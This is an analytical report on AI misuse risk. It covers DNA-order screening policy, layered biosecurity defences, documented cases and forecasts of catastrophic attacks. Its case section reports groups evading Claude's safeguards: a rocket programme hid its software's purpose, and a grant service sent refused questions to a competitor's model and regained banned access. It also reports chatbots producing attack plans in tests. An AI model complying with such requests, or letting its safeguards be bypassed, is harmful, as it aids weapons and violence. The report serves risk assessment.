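OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. It combines GPT-5.5 with the company's Codex Security tool and is meant to help defenders find flaws, check repairs and build protection into software from the start. Because attackers could also use these capabilities, OpenAI plans to pair them with identity checks and safeguards, according to ITPro. The announcement described the programme's purpose and is not evidence of how well it works.

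None of these figures measures how many attacks early access has prevented. Measuring that would require comparing break-ins at organisations with early access to break-ins at similar organisations without it. The partners are mostly large companies with strong security teams, which would make a fair comparison difficult.

### Vetted access for biologists

In biology, a head start is useful only if the people who make vaccines, tests and treatments can use the best systems. Safeguards can hinder these people, but a developer can check researchers' identities and give them fuller answers than it gives the public.

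The UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 to speed up research on diseases and medicines while preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its leading Gemini models and specialised science models.

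The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends secure access to leading AI systems for American biodefence, along with trained staff, curated data and facilities for testing the most sensitive capabilities. It recommends putting these in place before a crisis. Otherwise, vetting researchers, securing computers and teaching people to use a new system could take up much of the defenders' head start.

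The public evidence so far consists of plans and budgets, and it will take years to see whether they produce better defences. Vetting also does little to stop trusted insiders. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher linked to the anthrax letters, might well have passed it.

### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence generally has to obtain the DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if it finds a match. Screening works whether the customer got the idea from an AI system, a textbook or a colleague, so it would still offer some protection even if someone removed every safeguard from a model.

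Many DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but screening costs money and causes delays. Jason Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, wants the law to require it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he warns that suppliers that skip the checks may win business from those that don't, and that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

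On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that goes part of the way. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
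- New DNA-making machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy would stop such a person mainly if suppliers chose to screen all their customers. Two bills in Congress could extend the requirement to the rest of the market.

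王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays three American experts' views on the new US synthetic DNA policy from an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, although he found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and does not cover every way of making a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

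About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes putting screening on the agenda for talks between the two governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to sell to American customers. That would help, but a supplier with enough customers elsewhere could ignore those standards.

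ChinaTalk also warns that screening can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap. Suppose 120 people each try to buy dangerous DNA, and screening has an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is about 11%. This is much better than having no screening, when all 120 might succeed, but the risk is still too high if a single success could kill millions.

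The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so nobody can measure its results yet, but its history shows how long deployment can take. The White House issued it 15 months after the president's deadline, and suppliers and researchers have another 11 months to comply fully. That total of 26 months, for a measure that industry broadly supports, is slightly longer than the 24 months in the illustrative biology case. The screening companies responded quickly to the flaw found in 2025, which suggests that updating an existing defence is much faster than establishing a new one.

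### Layered defences against biological attack

Because every measure has gaps, RAND proposed a combination of nine in August 2026. They fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Screening customers and products, including DNA |
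| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring how people use AI, and sharing warning signs |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing the attacker, and rapid response to outbreaks |

Restrictions work best against lone attackers, and deterrence works best against states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes ideological groups as fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, so the first six measures matter most against the cultist. Rapid response could still save many lives after a release, even if it deterred nobody.

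Sharing information could reveal attackers whom no single organisation would notice. An AI company might see a few odd questions, a DNA supplier an unusual order, and an equipment seller a customer with no obvious laboratory. Each usually has an innocent explanation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that such signals can form a recognisable pattern when someone analyses them together, but that this requires a central system no organisation can provide alone. The system's operators would receive a lot of information about honest scientists and would have to investigate many false alarms.

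Nobody has tested all nine of RAND's proposed measures together. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises the RAND report's view of the danger as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", provided that governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop the safeguards. Several of the measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

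The hardest defences would take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer. If attackers need ten months after the first dangerous system exists, as in the illustrative biology case, work on a four-year defence has to begin at least 38 months before that system exists. Defenders who wait to ask a superintelligence what to build will be too late for these defences, even if its answer is perfect.

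In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes a broader strategy that does not depend on defenders asking first. He argues for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. Air filtration helps against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has thought of, so builders can install it without knowing what a future attacker will ask for. It does nothing about other routes of infection, and fitting it in most of the world's crowded buildings would be slow and expensive. But it would also reduce ordinary illness, which gives governments a reason to pay for it even if they doubt that a superintelligence will ever help anyone start a pandemic.

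## Recorded cases and forecasts of successful misuse

There is no public record of anyone using an AI system to cause a catastrophe. But people have used AI systems to work on missiles, plan raids and ask about explosives, and some of these cases are documented in enough detail to judge how much the system helped. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work. Outside computer intrusion, the user usually has to build something or go somewhere, so a helpful answer is only a small part of an attack.

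### Weapons projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons.

In one case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles. The group used Claude in place of human engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a rocket. It ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The group then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

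Claude clearly spared the group from having to hire programmers. It is less clear that this brought the group much closer to a working missile. Anthropic saw only part of the programme and has no evidence that the group ever fielded a weapon. Banning the accounts didn't undo all the help, because the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

The other five cases involved users in Russia and China.

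| Users | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a human decision | Tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| Person linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | Produced a proposal of over 200 pages |
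| Chinese military researcher | Software for planning how to jam and suppress air defences | Built 12 versions and set the default scenario to targets in Taiwan |
| Procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with civilian and military uses while hiding the final customer | Automated much of the paperwork |
| Chinese defence intelligence writer | Reports on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Wrote briefings for senior officials |

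The users who were developing weapons already had expertise and hardware. Claude sped up their work and provided cheap labour, which fits the concern that AI may currently help organisations with trained staff more than it helps beginners. None of these weapons spreads from one victim to the next, so even a successful project would not have been an example of the single catastrophic request that Nielsen describes.

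### Research on pathogens and toxins

The same Anthropic report contains five biology cases. The company withholds the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that any of them meant harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that users don't announce plans to cause harm (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. These changes could help scientists develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The filter stopped every exchange about the application, so Claude contributed nothing at that stage. But the request had come through an unauthorised service with dozens of scientific customers. The service's developers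 had a competitor's model answer the questions that Claude refused, and they regained access to Claude within days of losing their accounts. The research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher was left with two of its weakest. The company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

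Claude helped much more when a project looked harmless. Claude Opus 5 wrote an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes make a virus harmful also helps someone who wants to preserve or transfer those genes. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Both had mostly medical aims, and neither involved the known weapons of catastrophic potential that Anthropic had designed its filters to keep away from novices.

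These five cases show that scientists working on dangerous organisms want the best American models and will hide who they are to get them. None is a confirmed case of misuse, because none includes evidence that anyone intended harm or tried to build a biological weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

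Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check them without seeing the conversations. The company also uses the cases to argue for restricting its strongest biological tools to vetted users, a policy it already favoured. Still, it admits that Claude helped with several of the projects, which makes its account more believable than if it had reported that the safeguards always worked.

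### Boko Haram

The best evidence about an active terrorist organisation comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. Her study covers both of the group's main factions, including one affiliated with Islamic State. She published it on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

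The former members said they had used AI since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, plan raids and study failed attacks. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the systems they used. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says the factions set up dedicated AI units and trained people to use chatbots. She had expected adoption to be slower and less organised.

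Some of the advice seems to have changed how the group fought. In Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, one former member recalled that AI-assisted analysis had taught his faction to send out smaller, better-coordinated units instead of large numbers of fighters. Others learned how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. They also said AI was important in learning to use drones as weapons, Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. A former commander told her that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gave the group accuracy.

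These accounts are good evidence that the systems complied and that commanders valued the answers, but weaker evidence that the answers made attacks deadlier. The interviewees may have misremembered or exaggerated. Boko Haram also had years of combat experience, and there is no identical group without chatbots to compare it with. Juelich says the cases fall short of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear.

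On the day her study appeared, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a calmer assessment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) reports the CSIS finding that guns, improvised bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Experimenting with new weapons takes money and time, and it gives informers and intelligence services more to notice. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* likewise argues that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools and that many of the threats people expect from AI are still hypothetical.

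Boko Haram adopted AI faster than this view would predict, but used it for largely the expected purposes. It asked about bombs, drones and motorcycles, all of which it already had or could buy. A group that behaves this way has little need for a new pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that terrorists since 2001 have made only crude chemical and biological weapons, despite many warnings, but argues that AI and synthetic biology may make pathogens accessible to them. If so, past preferences would be a poor guide, since terrorists may have avoided pathogens mainly because they were difficult to work with.

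### Attacks by individuals

Investigators have found chatbot conversations in the records of several attackers. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself in a truck packed with fireworks and fuel, which then exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel and injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to federal court papers, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and an alleged accomplice had supplied him with materials.

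In both cases the chatbot answered at least some questions. People had carried out comparable attacks before chatbots existed, so any help it gave probably just saved time. The accomplice's materials may well have mattered more to the Palm Springs bombing than anything the chatbot wrote.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that people consulted AI models about making poisons in connection with the Red Fort attack in Delhi. He takes this as a sign that the models have some ability in this area, though nobody knows how much. An explosion in a car caused the deaths in that attack, so advice about poisons does not explain them.

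A fourth case is mainly about detection. OpenAI's staff flagged a user whose conversations suggested potential violence, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. Months later, the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to *Killer Apps*, a report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The flag doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with the shooting, and the ban didn't prevent it because the person didn't need the chatbot to carry it out.

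Tests suggest that chatbots often comply with requests for help planning attacks. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. The plans covered mass-casualty bombings in American cities and attacks on the electrical grid. CCDH and CNN posed as teenagers planning violence and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. DeepSeek's chatbot told one supposed attacker, "Happy (and safe) shooting!" DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a study that found a lower rate, with about a third of chatbots likely to help if asked in the right way.

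These tests measured only whether a system complied and what it wrote. They had no comparison group using a search engine, and no one tried to carry out the plans. The results suggest that refusals are less reliable for ordinary violence than developers' rules imply, at least when investigators choose the prompts.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The recorded cases can't show what share of malicious users succeed because of AI, since nobody knows how many malicious users there are, how many succeeded, or how many would have succeeded without AI.

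An AI company sees only its own users. Anthropic could no longer follow the blocked grant application once the service sent its questions to a competitor, and nobody monitors a person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Even among its own users, a company counts only the ones it catches. Anthropic published its most notable cases and gave no total, so its six weapons cases can't be used to estimate how many such projects there were. Even if those six were all it caught, the total would be 12 if it caught half of all projects and 300 if it caught one in fifty.

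The people who get caught are probably also unrepresentative of malicious users. Anthropic regards an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated. A careful attacker would leave fewer traces, so the cases may underrepresent the people most likely to succeed. Bans also interrupt projects before anyone learns whether they would have worked.

Successful misuse can also go unnoticed. Investigators who recover a bomb or a rocket can't tell from the debris whether a chatbot wrote its software or suggested its design. They learn this if they find the attacker's conversations, which is more likely after a lone attacker dies and leaves a phone behind than after a raid by an armed group in rural Nigeria.

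The outcome without AI is unknown in every case. The Las Vegas attack, unlike a trial, had no comparison group. Where the same information was easy to find elsewhere, the AI's help might have made no difference.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a major AI-enabled attack had been 10% in each of the past four years, there would still have been a 66% chance of seeing none. Systems in the first of those years were also much less capable than those of 2026. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts generate and refine detailed catastrophic scenarios before assigning them probabilities. This helps identify dangers that nobody has listed, but analysts still have to rely on judgement to estimate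 the probabilities.

### Forecasts of biological attacks

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Its main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants then revised their estimates for scenarios in which AI models had certain abilities, and for scenarios with certain safeguards.

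The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to about 0.4% if the models also had protections and screening of DNA orders was mandatory.

| | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
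| With the AI abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the AI abilities and the safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures, AI multiplies the risk by five and the safeguards remove more than 90% of the increase. But the participants assumed safeguards that worked much as described. DNA screening in the United States still exempts private customers, and anyone with an open model's parameters can often undo its refusals. As of late 2026 the safeguards are only partly in place, so the participants' reasoning would put the risk between 0.4% and 1.5%.

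"Human-caused" epidemics include those started by laboratory accidents, so only part of the estimated risk is misuse. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also 12,000 times smaller than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of humanity. Most participants did not expect AI to beat experts on the virology test until after 2030, but a model had already done so. They were wrong about the pace of AI, not its effect on epidemics, so their conditional estimate may still hold, but the higher figure applied sooner than they thought.

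The participants also could not have known about the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it. Forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed in that trial, which is a reason to suspect they overestimate the effect of high test scores elsewhere.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure using a simple model based on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also lets these graduates design worrying plans for using it. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

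Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic of this kind. A risk of 1.0% a year adds up to a little under 10% over ten years, so most of the expected harm comes from an event that would probably not happen in any given decade.

The 10-point condition is the easiest part of this estimate to test. The 2025 trial provides no evidence that that year's models met it, although the trial was too small to rule out a gain of several points. If a later trial with graduates found a 10-point gain, the paper's estimate would deserve much more weight.

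*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) forecasts, without giving exact probabilities, that AI will meaningfully increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism, mostly by making planning easier and faster. It adds that the harm could be more severe than the paper assumes if recent findings on biological weapons hold up.

### Judgements without a number

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a large expert review, assessed what AI tools trained on biological data can do but did not estimate the probability of an attack. It concluded that these tools could help redesign relatively simple structures such as toxins, but that no existing tool could design an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist. It also expected such tools to help detect outbreaks early and design vaccines and treatments.

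That verdict was reassuring about tools in early 2025, but it applied less to chatbots that coach a person through making a known virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put more emphasis on coaching, noting that several developers had strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. A developer's failure to rule this out is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

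### The first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first large cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may happen. Forecasts of attacks this size can be checked sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper on 15 October 2026. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent of the Boko Haram study.

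In the paper, a cyber, biological or chemical attack is major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Other kinds of attack, such as Boko Haram's raids, do not qualify however many people they kill.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the first attack to involve one of the three kinds of weapon that developers and government institutes already test for, and the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that applies all the known protections can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. Anthropic's biology cases fit this view, since the researchers its filters blocked either used weaker models or went elsewhere.

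He said there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now" and that something will happen eventually. He was more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, because there is less open research on those. Open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he thought an open model might match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

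Casper gave no probabilities in the interview, and his view of the timing is hard to score because "eventually" can never be proved wrong. His prediction about the type of model is easier to test, since an attack using a well-protected closed model would count against it. Learning soon if that prediction is right would help governments decide whether to worry more about open releases or about the leading companies' own products.

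Reaching the billion-dollar threshold is much easier than causing a catastrophe. The attacks on French refrigerators may have cost tens of millions of euros, so an AI-enabled terrorist attack some tens of times more costly would meet the threshold. A person could therefore accept all of Casper's expectations and still think a malicious user is unlikely ever to kill a million people.

### Bengio's poll, for misuse alone

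Bengio offers a way to estimate the risk from far more capable systems. He asks readers to assign their own probabilities to four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant changes to its rules:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone will deliberately order such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
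- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He combines all four into one formula. C concerns misalignment, so for misuse alone it drops out:

P(catastrophe from misuse) = P(A) × P(B) × (1 − P(D))

Bengio leaves the values to the reader. If A has a probability of 0.5, B has a probability of 0.9, and defences fail one time in ten, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5%. If defences fail half the time, the result is 22.5%.

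The next table starts from 4.5% and varies one factor at a time across illustrative ranges that informed people might defend.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Result at low value | Result at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable superhuman AI | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| Someone gives a catastrophic order | 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Defences fail | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.45% | 22.5% |

Disagreement about defences affects the total most. Choosing the low value for every factor gives 0.1%, while choosing every high value gives about 45%, a roughly 450-fold difference. Defences account for a factor of 50, the arrival of superhuman AI for a factor of 4.5, and the existence of a willing person for a factor of two.

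B has little effect on the total here because it requires only one person on Earth who is willing to give the order. Raising B from 0.9 to 1 increases the total by only a ninth. To reduce the risk much through B, a sceptic would have to believe that probably nobody will ever give the order, which is hard to believe after reading about Aum Shinrikyo. The number of people who give it still matters, but it affects the last factor in the formula, because the defences have to stop every one of them.

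Uncertainty about defences also pushes the estimate up, even for people who doubt the pessimistic figures. Bengio recommends that people average the result over the values they find plausible. Someone who finds a 1% and a 50% chance of defences failing equally plausible should use the average, 25.5%, which gives a total of 11.5%. That is about half the total for a 50% chance and 25 times the total for a 1% chance.

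The phrase "defences fail" covers every condition for a catastrophe after the request itself: compliance, a sound plan, its execution and the failure of ordinary defences. Suppose that the system complies 80% of the time and that each of the other three conditions then holds half the time. The probability that all four conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, the same value as in the first example, even though ordinary defences fail half the time.

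Two people can therefore agree on 10% for different reasons. One may trust governments to catch the attacker, while the other expects governments to fail but doubts that a cheap way to kill most of humanity exists. They would disagree about what to do, since only the first thinks more money for disease surveillance would help much. A convincing demonstration that mirror bacteria could be made cheaply would alarm the second person far more than the first, while a slow response to a natural epidemic would alarm the first far more.
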